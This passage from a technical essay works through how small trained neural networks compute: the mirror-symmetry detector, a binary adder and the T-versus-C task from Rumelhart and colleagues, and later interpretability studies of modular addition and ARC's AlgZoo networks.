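| *Nature*, weights to B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |
| 1985 report, sizes only | 3.2 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

Positions 1 and 6 mirror each other, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. Within each pair, the two weights to a hidden unit are equal in size and opposite in sign. Unit B has the same weights as unit A with all the signs reversed. The weight sizes for the three pairs are in a ratio close to 1:2:4 (about 1:2.0:3.9 in *Nature* and 1:2.0:4.0 in the report).

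In the 1985 network the weights grow from the outer pair to the inner pair, while in the *Nature* network the outer pair has the largest weights and the middle pair the smallest. The *Nature* caption gives the ratio as 1:2:4 but not the order, which is 4:1:2 from the outside in. Any order works, because the three pairs play the same role in the task.

Both hidden units in the *Nature* network have a weight of −8.8 to the output unit, whose bias is 6.4. The output unit is therefore on unless a hidden unit turns it off. At one point, the 1985 report mistakenly uses "turn on" to describe a hidden unit's effect on the output unit, although the weight between them is −9.4. The book version, Rumelhart (1986), repeats the error. In *Nature*, Rumelhart and colleagues correctly wrote that the hidden unit suppresses the output.

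### Two strings worked through

The hidden units have negative biases. The calculation below uses −1.1 for both, which puts the outputs for symmetric and non-symmetric strings about equally far from 0.5. Any value between about −2.4 and −0.6 would give the right answers.

Take the symmetric string 101101, and then switch on its second input to get 111101, which is no longer symmetric:

| | 101101 | 111101 |
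|---|---|---|
| Inputs' total to A | 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0 | 0 − 3.6 = −3.6 |
| Inputs' total to B | −14.2 − 7.1 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 0 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 |
| Activity of A | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Activity of B | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Output net input | 6.4 − 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.0 | 6.4 − 0.1 − 8.1 = −1.8 |
| Output | 0.88 | 0.14 |

In the symmetric string, every active input has an active partner that cancels it. The extra input in the second string has no active partner, so its weights of −3.6 in A and 3.6 in B are left over. This is nearly the hardest case for the network, because the mismatch is in the pair with the smallest weights.

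Across all 64 strings, the network outputs 0.88 for each of the 8 symmetric ones and between 0.08 and 0.16 for each of the other 56. The hidden units aren't saturated. On a symmetric string each has an activity of 0.25, and together they lower the output unit's net input by 4.4. Treating them as off doesn't change the classification, because if their activities were exactly 0 or 1, the output would be 0.998 for symmetric strings and 0.08 for the others, still on the right sides of 0.5.

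### Why only symmetric strings cancel

A few lines of arithmetic show that the two strings above are typical. For each mirror pair, subtract the right input from the left to get a difference d, which is 0 if they match and 1 or −1 if they don't. Because the two weights in a pair are equal and opposite, a hidden unit responds only to these differences. Number the pairs by the size of their weights and divide everything by the smallest weight. The total from the inputs is then

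d₁ + 2d₂ + 4d₃

The minus signs on some of the weights can be left out, because each d can be positive or negative anyway.

Suppose the total is zero. The terms 2d₂ and 4d₃ are even, so d₁ must be even too, and the only even value it can take is 0. Dividing by 2 then gives d₂ + 2d₃ = 0, so by the same reasoning d₂ is 0, and then d₃ is 0. The total is therefore zero only if all three pairs match. Because it is always a whole number, any mismatch leaves it at least 1 away from zero.

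Unit B receives the same total with the opposite sign. Any mismatch therefore gives one hidden unit a total of at least 1 and the other −1 or less. A bias of −0.5 keeps both units off when both totals are zero and lets exactly one turn on otherwise.

This also shows how to build the network by hand. For n mirror pairs, the weights from the left half to unit A are 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 2^(n−1), and the weights from the right half are their negatives. Unit B has the same weights with opposite signs. Both hidden units have a bias of −0.5 and a weight of −1 to the output unit, which has a bias of 0.5. With logistic units, multiplying every weight and bias by 10 brings the output close to 0 or 1. If the string has an odd number of inputs, the middle one has no partner and gets a weight of zero.

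### What each hidden unit tests

The published explanation is that each of the eight patterns on one side of the midpoint contributes a different total, so only its mirror image can cancel it. This is correct, and the hidden units can also be described as comparing two binary numbers. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of a three-digit binary number. If unit A's weights from the left half are 4, 2 and 1 from the outside in, its total is L − R, where L and R are the left and right halves, each read as a binary number from the outside in. Unit A comes on if L is larger, unit B comes on if R is larger, and the output unit stays on if neither hidden unit comes on.

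For example, the left half of 110001 is 110, or 6, and the right half, read from the outside in, is 100, or 4. Unit A therefore receives 6 − 4 = 2 and comes on. Reversing the string swaps the two numbers, so unit B comes on instead. Each hidden unit is on for 28 of the 56 non-symmetric strings, and comparing the two numbers identifies these strings without listing all 28.

The *Nature* network makes the same comparison with the digits in an unusual order. The outer input is the fours digit, the inner input is the twos digit, and the middle input is the ones digit, with 0 and 1 swapped because its weight has the opposite sign. Any of the 6 orders of the three pairs works with any of the 8 choices of signs, which gives 48 arrangements. These come in pairs that differ only in which hidden unit is called A. All 48 are relabelings of one solution, like the 40,320 binary codes of the encoder.

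### What the task forces on the hidden units

If two hidden threshold units are both off on every symmetric string, they cannot split the mismatches unevenly, with one unit detecting most of them, as the following argument shows.

The non-symmetric string 100000 and its reverse, 000001, together have one active input at each end. So do the two symmetric strings 000000 and 100001. Whatever a unit's weights are, its totals for the two non-symmetric strings therefore have the same sum as its totals for the two symmetric ones. If both symmetric totals are below the unit's threshold, the other two can't both be above it.

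The argument works for any non-symmetric string. One of the two symmetric strings has every mismatched pair switched off, the other has every mismatched pair switched on, and both keep the matching pairs as they are. So a unit that is off for all symmetric strings can come on for a non-symmetric string or its reverse, but not both. The network therefore needs at least two hidden units, and if it has only two, one must come on for the string and the other for its reverse.

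This explains why the tests are mirror images, but the weights match more closely in size than the task requires. With weights of 3 and −2, for example, switching on both inputs of a pair would add 1 to the total even though the pair matches. The unit still works as long as the threshold separates the symmetric strings from the mismatches it has to detect. But the leftover 1 carries no information about symmetry and brings some symmetric strings closer to the threshold, so reducing it lowers the error. Training that continues after all the answers are right should therefore bring the weights closer to balance.

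With direct connections from the inputs to the output, one hidden unit would be enough, as it was for XOR. Suppose the output unit receives L − R directly and has a bias of 0.5, so that it is on whenever L is at least as large as R. A hidden unit that comes on when L is larger than R, with a weight of −8 to the output, then turns the output off in those cases, because L − R is never more than 7. The output is therefore on only when L equals R.

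### Why training finds 1:2:4

Other sets of three weights also work. To compare them, call the weights of the three pairs a, b and c, from smallest to largest, and require every mismatch to leave the total at least 1 away from zero. A mismatch in one pair requires a to be at least 1. Mismatches in two pairs can pull in opposite directions, so b must be at least a + 1, and c at least b + 1. If all three pairs mismatch, the largest can pull against the other two, which gives a total of c − a − b. That total must also be at least 1 in size, and there are two ways to achieve this:

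- If c is at least a + b + 1, the smallest possible weights are 1, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 21.
- If c is at most a + b − 1, then a must be at least 2, because c is at least b + 1. The smallest possible weights are 2, 3 and 4, and their squares add up to 29.

The sum of squares measures how far the weights are from zero. Training starts with small weights and enlarges them a little at a time, so it is more likely to reach a solution that needs smaller weights. This is a reason to expect the 1:2:4 ratio, but it doesn't guarantee it. Rumelhart and colleagues mention shrinking the weights during training only for the family-tree task, so there is no evidence that the symmetry experiment penalized large weights directly.

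The 1:2:4 ratio also helps later in training. With the same sum of squared weights, a network with weights in the ratio 1:2:4 keeps its hardest strings about 17% farther from zero than one with 2:3:4. Those strings contribute much of the remaining error, so training can still push the weights toward 1:2:4 after the network has the right answers.

The two solutions differ in what the hidden units test. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the mismatched pair with the largest weight determines which hidden unit comes on, much as the first differing letter determines alphabetical order. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, two pairs that mismatch in the same direction outweigh the third. For a given order of the pairs and choice of signs, the two rules disagree on two of the 64 strings. If the outer pair has the largest weight and the weights on the left are all positive, they are 100110 and its reverse, 011001.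 In 100110, the outer pair has its 1 on the left, while the other two pairs have theirs on the right.

A network can't move gradually from one solution to the other while its weights stay balanced. At some point c would have to equal a + b, and 100110 would then give both hidden units a total of zero, so the network would wrongly classify it as symmetric. The two solutions are therefore separate, like the 16 kinds of XOR network, whereas the encoder's codes could change gradually into one another without a failure.

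### How often training succeeds

The 1985 and 1986 accounts each show a single six-input network and do not say how many runs failed. cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a 2026 reimplementation, trained the same architecture from 30 random starts, for up to 5,000 sweeps each. It coded the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The results were:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| All 64 strings right, weights close to 1:2:4 | 17 |
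| All 64 strings right, other weights | 3 |
| Stuck at 90% to 94% of strings right | 6 |
| Stuck at "not symmetric" for every string | 4 |

In one successful run, the weight sizes from the outside in were 1.90, 3.79 and 7.55, a ratio of 1:1.99:3.97. With inputs of −1 and 1, the two members of a mismatched pair differ by 2 instead of 1, so each weight has twice the effect. Doubling the weights gives 3.8, 7.6 and 15.1, close to the 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 in *Nature*. The largest weights are on the inner pair. cybertronai describes this as an exact match with the 1986 figure, but it matches the 1985 network. In other runs, the largest weights could be on any of the three pairs.

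The three runs with other weights may be examples of the 2:3:4 solution. For each, the project reports one ratio between 1.3 and 1.6. A network with weights of 2, 3 and 4 would have two ratios in that range, since 3/2 is 1.5 and 4/3 is about 1.33. If the other ratio was near 2, the weights would be something else, perhaps an uneven 1:2:4 that training had not finished adjusting. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. One could find out by comparing the largest weight with the sum of the other two, or by checking which hidden unit comes on for the string on which the two solutions disagree.

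The recorded run supports the idea that training adjusts the ratio late. The network first got all 64 strings right at sweep 1,061. Before that, the ratios between neighboring pairs were between about 1.0 and 1.5. Both had approached 2 within about 50 sweeps of sweep 1,061, so the ratio did not come from the random initial weights.

The error stayed near 0.054 for most of the time before the breakthrough. This is close to the 0.0547 that results from a constant output of 1/8, the share of strings that are symmetric. The network had apparently learned how common symmetry is but not how to recognize it. cybertronai instead attributes the plateau to an output of about 0 for every string, which would give an error of 0.0625 on the project's scale. Rounding 1/8 down gives the answer "not symmetric" every time, which is right for 56 of 64 strings, or 87.5%. Four runs never got beyond this.

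A failure rate of one in three is hard to reconcile with Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 impression that training very rarely gets stuck. They added in *Nature* that they had met bad local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task. The symmetry network has the fewest hidden units its architecture allows, so it is the kind of network where they would have expected trouble. cybertronai suspects that they either picked successful starts or disturbed the weights whenever training stalled, and says they did the latter in their XOR experiments. The 1985 account of XOR doesn't mention disturbing the weights, only raising the learning rate.

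The sweep counts are also hard to compare, because the two procedures used quite different step sizes and input codes. The *Nature* procedure adds up the error over all 64 strings before each weight change, while the reimplementation averages it. The reimplementation's learning rate of 0.3 therefore corresponds to only about 0.005 in the original procedure, which used 0.1. Despite these differences, the 1,425 sweeps reported in *Nature* fall within the reimplementation's range of 972 to 2,025 for successful runs, whose median was 1,230. The failure rate of the 1986 procedure remains unknown.

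The three pairs can mismatch in 26 ways, counting the direction of each mismatch, and these produce only 14 different totals. For example, a mismatch in the smallest pair alone can give a total of 1, and so can opposite mismatches in the smallest and middle pairs, since 2 − 1 = 1. The project's explanation of the weights ignores direction, so it wrongly counts seven ways to mismatch, each with a different total. The network still works because it only has to distinguish zero from everything else.

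### Longer strings need exponentially precise weights

Two hidden units are enough for strings of any length, but in the recipe the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest doubles with every added pair of inputs. The ratio is 512 for 20 inputs (10 pairs) and about 2.1 billion for 64 inputs (32 pairs).

No choice of weights can avoid this growth. Two different left halves must never contribute the same total, or a right half that mirrors one of them would also cancel the other. The weights therefore need distinct subset sums, meaning that no two selections of weights add up to the same number. With n pairs there are 2^n selections, and their sums must be at least 1 apart. These sums all lie between zero and the sum of all the weights, so the weights must add up to at least 2^n − 1.

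A slightly longer argument gives a stronger result. If each weight has an even chance of being selected, the variance of the total (its average squared distance from the mean) is one quarter of the sum of the squared weights. The 2^n totals are at least 1 apart, so their variance can't be smaller than that of 2^n consecutive whole numbers, which is (4^n − 1)/12. The sum of the squared weights must therefore be at least

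(4^n − 1)/3

Powers of two reach this minimum exactly. For three pairs, the minimum is 63/3 = 21, the value found above for 1:2:4. The preference for doubling weights is therefore not limited to strings of length six.

The same formula puts a lower limit of about 0.58 × 2^n/√n on the largest weight, so the largest weight must grow exponentially with n. Some sets of weights have a smaller maximum than powers of two. For four pairs, 3, 5, 6 and 7 have distinct subset sums, while powers of two go up to 8. Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, which would remove the √n from the limit.

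The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also shows that the precision the weights need is a better measure of difficulty than the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. That ratio is only 2.3, but the network has to distinguish totals that differ by 1 while adding up weights several times larger. The required precision grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Suppose that a device stores each weight in the power-of-two recipe to within 1%. With four pairs, the errors on a symmetric string can add up to 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5. With five pairs they can reach 0.62, and the network may wrongly report a mismatch.

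This is the problem of precision that Minsky and Papert had raised about their own machines. They complained that perceptron researchers paid little attention to the amount of information in the weights, and they saw no value in experiments that ignored limits which would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up". With threshold units, the symmetry network has the same form as a machine their book calls a Gamba perceptron, in which each intermediate unit is a threshold unit that may receive the whole input.

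Only part of their complaint applies here. They gave cases in which storing the weights takes more information than storing the entire class of patterns, but the symmetry network is far from that extreme. Its largest weight needs about n binary digits, so the total for all the weights grows roughly as n², while the number of symmetric strings grows as 2^n. For 32 pairs, the weights need a few thousand binary digits, whereas a list of the symmetric strings would have more than four billion entries.

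Symmetry is an easy task in Minsky and Papert's own terms. They called a property conjunctively local if it holds exactly when every test in a set passes, with each test depending on only a few points. Their example was convexity, which one can check three points at a time. Symmetry needs only a two-point test for each mirror pair. They showed that a perceptron can combine such tests with equal weights, however many there are. For symmetry, this is the obvious design with two hidden units per pair, and its weights don't grow with the number of pairs.

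The exponential weights are therefore the price of using only two hidden units. A designer can pay less by dividing the pairs into groups and giving each group its own two hidden units. The output unit stays on only if all the hidden units are off. For a string of 64 inputs, the options include:

| Hidden units | Pairs in each group | Largest weight, if the smallest is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |
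| 4 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 8 | 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 |

The two-unit solution, which Rumelhart and colleagues admired for its elegance, is much harder to achieve with 32 input pairs than with three. Using eight hidden units removes most of the difficulty, and the explanation of the network stays almost as short because each group still compares two binary numbers.

Longer strings also make training harder because symmetric strings become rarer. Only one string in 2^n is symmetric, where n is the number of mirrored pairs, so with 20 inputs the answer "not symmetric" is right for 99.9% of strings. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one symmetric example. During the flat stretch of training, when a network has learned only how rare symmetry is, its error would already be very close to zero. The training sample could include more symmetric strings, but that would change the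 task. Rumelhart and colleagues did not print a network for a longer string or give the greatest length they tried. cybertronai lists the effect of length on the success rate as an open question.

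## Binary addition and the T-versus-C task: solutions that were only partly explained

Rumelhart and colleagues explained what both hidden units of the symmetry network do, but they only partly explained a network that adds two binary numbers. They described two of its three hidden units, called the third more complex, and found it somewhat difficult to see why the network always gets the right answer. Their table of hidden activities contains enough information to explain most of the rest.

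### The hand-designed adder

In the binary addition task, the network adds two two-bit numbers. Each has a high-order bit, worth 2, and a low-order bit, worth 1, so 11 + 01 is 3 + 1, which equals 4, or 100 in binary. Four input units hold the two numbers, and three output units give the sum, which ranges from 0 to 6.

Rumelhart and colleagues first designed a network by hand. The inputs connect directly to the outputs, and two hidden units do the carrying, as in addition on paper:

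- The first carry unit comes on when both low-order bits are on.
- The second carry unit comes on when at least two of these three units are on: the two high-order inputs and the first carry unit.

The low output unit receives +1 from each low-order input and −2 from the first carry unit, as in the hand-designed XOR network. The middle output unit receives +1 from each high-order input, +1 from the first carry unit and −2 from the second. The top output unit copies the second carry unit. For 11 + 11, both carry units are on, so the low output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the middle one 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. The answer is 110, or 6.

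The design extends to numbers of any length. Adding two m-bit numbers takes 2m input units, m hidden units and m + 1 output units, and no weight is larger than 2. But each carry unit depends on the one before it, so the carry has to pass through all of them in turn.

### Why two hidden units often failed

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network in which every input unit connected to every hidden and output unit, and every hidden unit connected to every output unit. They also connected one hidden unit to the other, but left out the reverse connection because it would have created a loop.

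Training sometimes found essentially the hand-designed network, except that the top output unit worked directly from the inputs. "Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation" describes this unit as on whenever three or more inputs are on. That is true but incomplete, because 10 + 10 also gives 100 with only two inputs on. The unit must be on whenever the sum is at least 4. A single unit can do this with weights of 2 from the high-order inputs, weights of 1 from the low-order inputs and a threshold of 3.5.

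Training failed about half the time. The networks got every sum right except 11 + 11, for which they gave 100 instead of 110. The paper attributes this to the wrong hidden unit taking on the low-order XOR. In the hand-designed network, the first carry unit has to send its activity to the second. If the receiving unit becomes the first carry unit instead, the other hidden unit has no access to the carry. The middle output bit can't influence which unit takes this role, because it depends on the carry and so the network learns it later.

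In most of the other tasks, swapping two hidden units makes no difference, so it doesn't matter which unit learns which role. Rumelhart and colleagues had found no other task that reliably led to local minima. With one extra hidden unit, the network always learned to add two-bit numbers, and they thought longer numbers might require two or three extra units.

A 2026 reimplementation, cybertronai's *Binary addition (two 2-bit numbers)*, failed in every run with two hidden units. But it had no direct connections from input to output, which makes the task much harder because two saturated hidden units can produce only four codes for the task's seven different answers. The result therefore doesn't show how often the 1985 architecture fails.

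### The third hidden unit

Rumelhart and colleagues printed a network with three hidden units, trained with 3,020 presentations of each input pattern at a learning rate of 0.5. They described one hidden unit as on when the sum is less than two and another as on when neither low-order bit is on. They said only that the conditions for the third were more complex.

The table below regroups their sixteen input patterns by sum. The three digits of each hidden code represent, in order, the "less than two" unit, the unexplained unit, and the "no low-order bit" unit. For sums of 4 or more, the remainder is the sum minus 4.

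| Sum | Inputs | Hidden code | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00+00 | 111 | 0 | 000 |
| 1 | 00+01, 01+00 | 110 | 1 | 001 |
| 2 | 00+10, 10+00 | 011 | 2 | 010 |
| 2 | 01+01 | 010 | 2 | 010 |
| 3 | 00+11, 01+10, 10+01, 11+00 | 010 | 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 10+10 | 001 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 01+11, 11+01 | 000 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 10+11, 11+10 | 000 | 1 | 101 |
| 6 | 11+11 | 000 | 2 | 110 |

The unexplained unit tests whether the sum is less than four. It is on for the ten patterns that meet this condition and off for the other six, and these sixteen patterns are all the possible inputs. Its value is always the opposite of the top output bit, so it acts as the second carry unit with on and off reversed.

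The authors may have missed this because they were counting active inputs, as they did in describing the top output bit. Counted that way, the unit looks complicated because it is on when zero or one inputs are active and off when three or four are, but when two are active, its state depends on which two. Counting each high-order bit as 2 removes the complication.

### How the middle output bit works

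The low output bit is easy to explain. Its unit is on by default, and either the "no low-order bit" unit or the two low-order inputs together can turn it off, as in the trained XOR network.

The middle output bit is harder because the hidden codes don't determine it. The code 000 occurs with sums of 4, 5 and 6, but the middle bit must be off for 4 and 5 and on for 6. The output unit must therefore also use its direct connections from the inputs.

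In the table, the middle bit is on when the remainder is at least 2. The output unit can apply this rule with a weight of 2 from each high-order input, 1 from each low-order input and 4 from the "less than four" unit, and a bias of −5.5. For a sum of 3, its net input is 3 + 4 − 5.5 = 1.5. For a sum of 5, the hidden unit is off and the net input is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. The net input always equals the remainder minus 1.5, so its sign is correct for all sixteen patterns.

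Training may not have found exactly these weights, but the table determines most of their signs if the hidden units are saturated. The middle bit is on for 11 + 11. Turning off any one of the four inputs turns the middle bit off but leaves the hidden code at 000, so all four inputs must have positive weights. Going from 01 + 01 to 01 + 11 turns on another input, yet the middle bit turns off. The only hidden unit that changes is the "less than four" unit, which turns off, so its weight must be positive and larger than the weight of the added input. For 10 + 11, the middle bit is off even though three inputs with positive weights are on and no hidden unit is active, so the bias must be negative.

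Rumelhart and colleagues said only that the network is balanced so that the connections give the correct answer. Under the rule, one bias has to separate sums of 1 from sums of 2 when the "less than four" unit is on, and sums of 5 from sums of 6 when it is off. With the input weights above, the bias must be between −5 and −6, and its size must exceed the hidden unit's weight by between 1 and 2. This balance is easy to miss in a diagram because no single connection shows it.

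### A simpler adder from the same table

The rule for the middle bit doesn't use the "less than two" unit, so a network can add two-bit numbers correctly with only the "less than four" and "no low-order bit" units. The trained network may still rely on the "less than two" unit, however, and removing it without adjusting the other weights could cause errors.

The authors had often found better designs by studying networks with spare hidden units, but they published no such study of the addition network.

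The simpler adder also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the failures. Both of the adder's hidden units work directly from the inputs, so neither needs a signal from the other, and either can take either role. When training gave the low-order XOR to the "wrong" unit, the other could still have learned to detect sums of less than four. That assignment did rule out the hand-designed solution, as the paper said, but a correct set of weights still existed in every case, so the paper was wrong that the problem could no longer be solved.

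Why the failed networks got stuck is unclear, because their weights were not printed. Their error is easy to reproduce, however. A middle output unit that comes on only for sums of 2 and 3 is right for every pattern except 11 + 11. Only that one pattern in sixteen then supplies an error signal, and correcting the error requires the unit to separate a sum of 6 from a sum of 5.

The simpler adder can add two m-bit numbers with m hidden units, since each hidden unit can compute one carry directly from all the lower bits. But its weights then have to follow the place values 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the largest weight doubles with each added bit, as it does with each added pair in the symmetry network. The design with a chain of carry units avoids this growth.

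### T versus C: one set of weights for the whole grid

In the T-versus-C task, a network must output 1 for a T and 0 for a C, wherever the shape is on a grid and whichever of four orientations it is in. The T has a bar of three squares and a stem of two. The C has the same bar, with one square attached to each end on the same side.

Moving one square turns the T into the C. Both figures also have the same distances between their squares: four pairs are 1 apart, two are √2 apart, two are 2 apart and two are √5 apart. A network therefore can't distinguish the figures by measuring pairs of squares and has to consider at least three squares at once. In Minsky and Papert's terms, the task has order three.

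Rumelhart and colleagues arranged the hidden units in a grid. Each received input from a 3×3 window of the image, and neighboring windows overlapped. To keep the weights of all the hidden units identical, the procedure added up the weight changes that back-propagation computed for each unit and applied the total to all of them. The hidden units were thus copies of one detector at different positions, and whatever the network learned at one position applied at all the others. Eight training patterns, the two letters in four orientations each, were therefore enough. LeCun (1989) similarly described scanning an image with a single unit, and credited the weight-sharing technique to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

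Sharing leaves very little to interpret. If the hidden units also share one weight to the output, the network has only twelve adjustable numbers: nine weights and a bias for the detector, the weight to the output, and the output bias. Different runs nevertheless produced different detectors, and the authors printed four:

| Detector | Response to a T | Response to a C |
|---|---|---|
| Positive center, negative surround | one unit receives +1 | no unit receives more than 0 |
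| Vertical bar | one unit receives +2 | no unit receives more than +1 |
| Diagonal bar | five units come on | three units come on |
| All weights negative, positive bias | 21 units turn off | 20 units turn off |

The first detector has a weight of 2 in the center and −1 in the eight surrounding squares. It responds to the end of the T's stem, which touches only one other square, counting diagonals. A hidden unit centered there receives 2 − 1 = 1. Every square of a C touches at least two others, so no unit centered on a C receives more than 0. With a hidden bias of −0.5, one unit turns on for every T and none for any C.

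The vertical-bar detector can have weights of 1 in its middle column and −1 on either side. If a T is upright or upside down, the middle column can cover the two squares of the stem, for a total of 2. If the T lies on its side, the middle column can cover the three squares of the crossbar, but one square of the stem falls on a weight of −1, so the total is again 2. No position on a C gives more than 1.

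### When no unit distinguishes the letters

The all-negative detector was the most common. Each hidden unit is on by default and turns off if any part of a letter enters its window. A single unit therefore can't tell a T from a C, and the answer depends on how many units have turned off.

The counts of 21 and 20 follow from the shapes. The bar of three squares touches 15 windows in either letter. In a T, each of the two stem squares adds three more, for a total of 21. In a C, each of the two end squares reaches three new windows, but they share one, so the total is 15 + 5 = 20. The paper calls this a compactness detector because the C is the more compact letter.

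The difference comes entirely from saturation. Each square lies in nine windows, so the five squares of either letter make 45 contacts with windows. If hidden units only added up their inputs, their combined response would be the same for a T and a C. But a unit that is already off can't turn off again, so overlapping contacts count only once, and the C has more overlap.

This explanation is complete in the sense that it predicts the right answer for every position and orientation away from the edges. It also shows that the output unit must respond to a difference of one hidden unit. On a grid of 100 hidden units, 79 would stay on for a T and 80 for a C. To move the output from 0.1 to 0.9, this difference must change the output's net input by 4.4, so each hidden unit needs a weight of −4.4. The output bias must then be about 4.4 × 79.5, or 350, to cancel the units that stay on.

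The authors said that the learning extends readily to arbitrarily large fields, but in their most common solution, a larger field would need a larger output bias. The center-surround solution doesn't have this problem because its hidden units are off by default, so an output weight of 4.4 and a bias of −2.2 work on a field of any size.

They linked the frequency of this solution to the general predominance of negative weights but did not report how many runs produced each detector. Each solution took about 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns.

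### More detectors than names

cybertronai's *T-C discrimination* repeated the task with four shared detectors in place of one. All ten runs classified the eight patterns correctly, after between 808 and 1,455 sweeps. The margins were small. In the recorded run, which used a target of 0 for T and 1 for C, the outputs were about 0.34 to 0.48 for the Ts and 0.52 to 0.68 for the Cs.

A program then sorted the 40 detectors by the shape of their weights. It found 12 bar detectors, 11 with a center and surround of opposite sign, and 5 compactness detectors. The other 12 fitted none of these types. The project reports that every type from the original work emerged in every run, but with only five compactness detectors across ten runs, at least five runs had none.

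The label also means something different here. The program applied it when more than 55% of the total weight, ignoring signs, lay in one 2×2 block. In the 1985 compactness detector, all nine weights are about equal, so any 2×2 block contains only about 44% of the total. The program would therefore have put the most common 1985 solution among the 12 it left unlabeled. A detector without a familiar shape may still have a simple function, which in this case becomes clear only after counting the responses of the whole grid.

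cybertronai suggests removing the detectors one at a time to find out whether the unnamed ones do distinct work or duplicate the others. Without such a test, nobody can say whether the four detectors in a run solve the task in one way or combine several partial solutions.

### The authors' warning

Directly after describing the addition network, Rumelhart and colleagues cautioned that most of their examples so far had hidden units with quite simple interpretations. (The next task, negation, reduces to three XORs and is equally easy to read.) They said that hidden units are much more often "not readily interpreted", especially when a network has more of them than the task requires. They explained that training has very little tendency to give each unit a separate meaning, and that the pattern of activity over all the hidden units is usually what matters.

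The addition network is weaker evidence for this warning than it seemed, because its third unit does have a simple description. The all-negative T-versus-C detector is better evidence. Each unit's test is easy to describe, but its result alone gives no information about which letter is present, so an explanation has to include how the output unit combines the results.

The warning also shows a conflict in the authors' method. A spare hidden unit let the network learn addition reliably, and spare units often led the authors to better designs. But spare units also made the trained network harder to read, and the authors had to read it to find the simpler design.

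*What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes two stronger statements of the difficulty. Mozer and Smolensky wrote in 1989 that opening up a trained network reveals only "a big pile of goo", and Robinson suggested in 1992 that people might have to accept that mature networks are inexplicable.

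## Later attempts to explain a whole small network: modular addition and the second-largest number

In the 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability again tried to explain entire trained networks. They found a short algorithm in one network with more than 200,000 weights. They have so far failed to explain another with 432 weights, partly because they held the explanation to a stricter standard.

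### Addition on a circle

The first network adds two numbers modulo 113, so the sum starts again from 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock do after 12. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network eventually got the others right too.

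The algorithm they read from the weights treats numbers as angles. The network converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which places the 113 numbers around a circle. It then multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

A similar identity gives the sine. Each candidate answer c receives a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With a single k, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35, so its total is well below that of the correct answer.

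Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else improved its performance.

Later work showed that networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition, as they can for XOR. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying them. The sum a + b determines which line through the center the midpoint lies on, but the midpoint's distance from the center depends on a − b. These networks' outputs are therefore less confident for some pairs than for others with the same sum.

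Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an explanation of a small transformer's weights to prove how accurately it finds the largest of several numbers. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) reports that checking every input gives the exact accuracy but makes a very long proof, while the shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. For modular addition, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the networks that average. They found that each hidden unit contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve, and used this to bound the hidden layer's error without running the network on every sum.

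The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that supported the first of these proof projects, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the task, and these allowances loosen the bound. ARC prefers to assume that there is no interaction until someone points one out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, though nobody has proved it. ARC's own analysis of the transformer that finds the largest number gave estimates much closer to the transformer's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

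### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC argued that researchers had put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 2, −1, 5, the answer is the first position. These networks are recurrent: they read one number at a time and use the same weights to update the same hidden units at every step. For a list of n numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the equations are

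h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)
scores = W_oh hₙ

Here h is the vector of hidden activities. W_hi holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, W_hh the weights between hidden units, and W_oh the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. There are no biases. The network gives each position in the input list a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden units and a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd weights, which gives 10 for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for 16 units and ten numbers. ARC wanted to explain how accurate each network is on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

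### The 10-parameter network

The second-largest number in a list of two is the smaller one, so this network only has to compare them. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

To make the weights easier to read, ARC rescaled the hidden units. If one multiplies all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divides all the weights out of it by the same number, the network's outputs stay the same. This makes it possible to set the two input weights to exactly 1 and −1. If A and B are the two hidden units, the weights then have the following pattern:

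| Connection | Weight |
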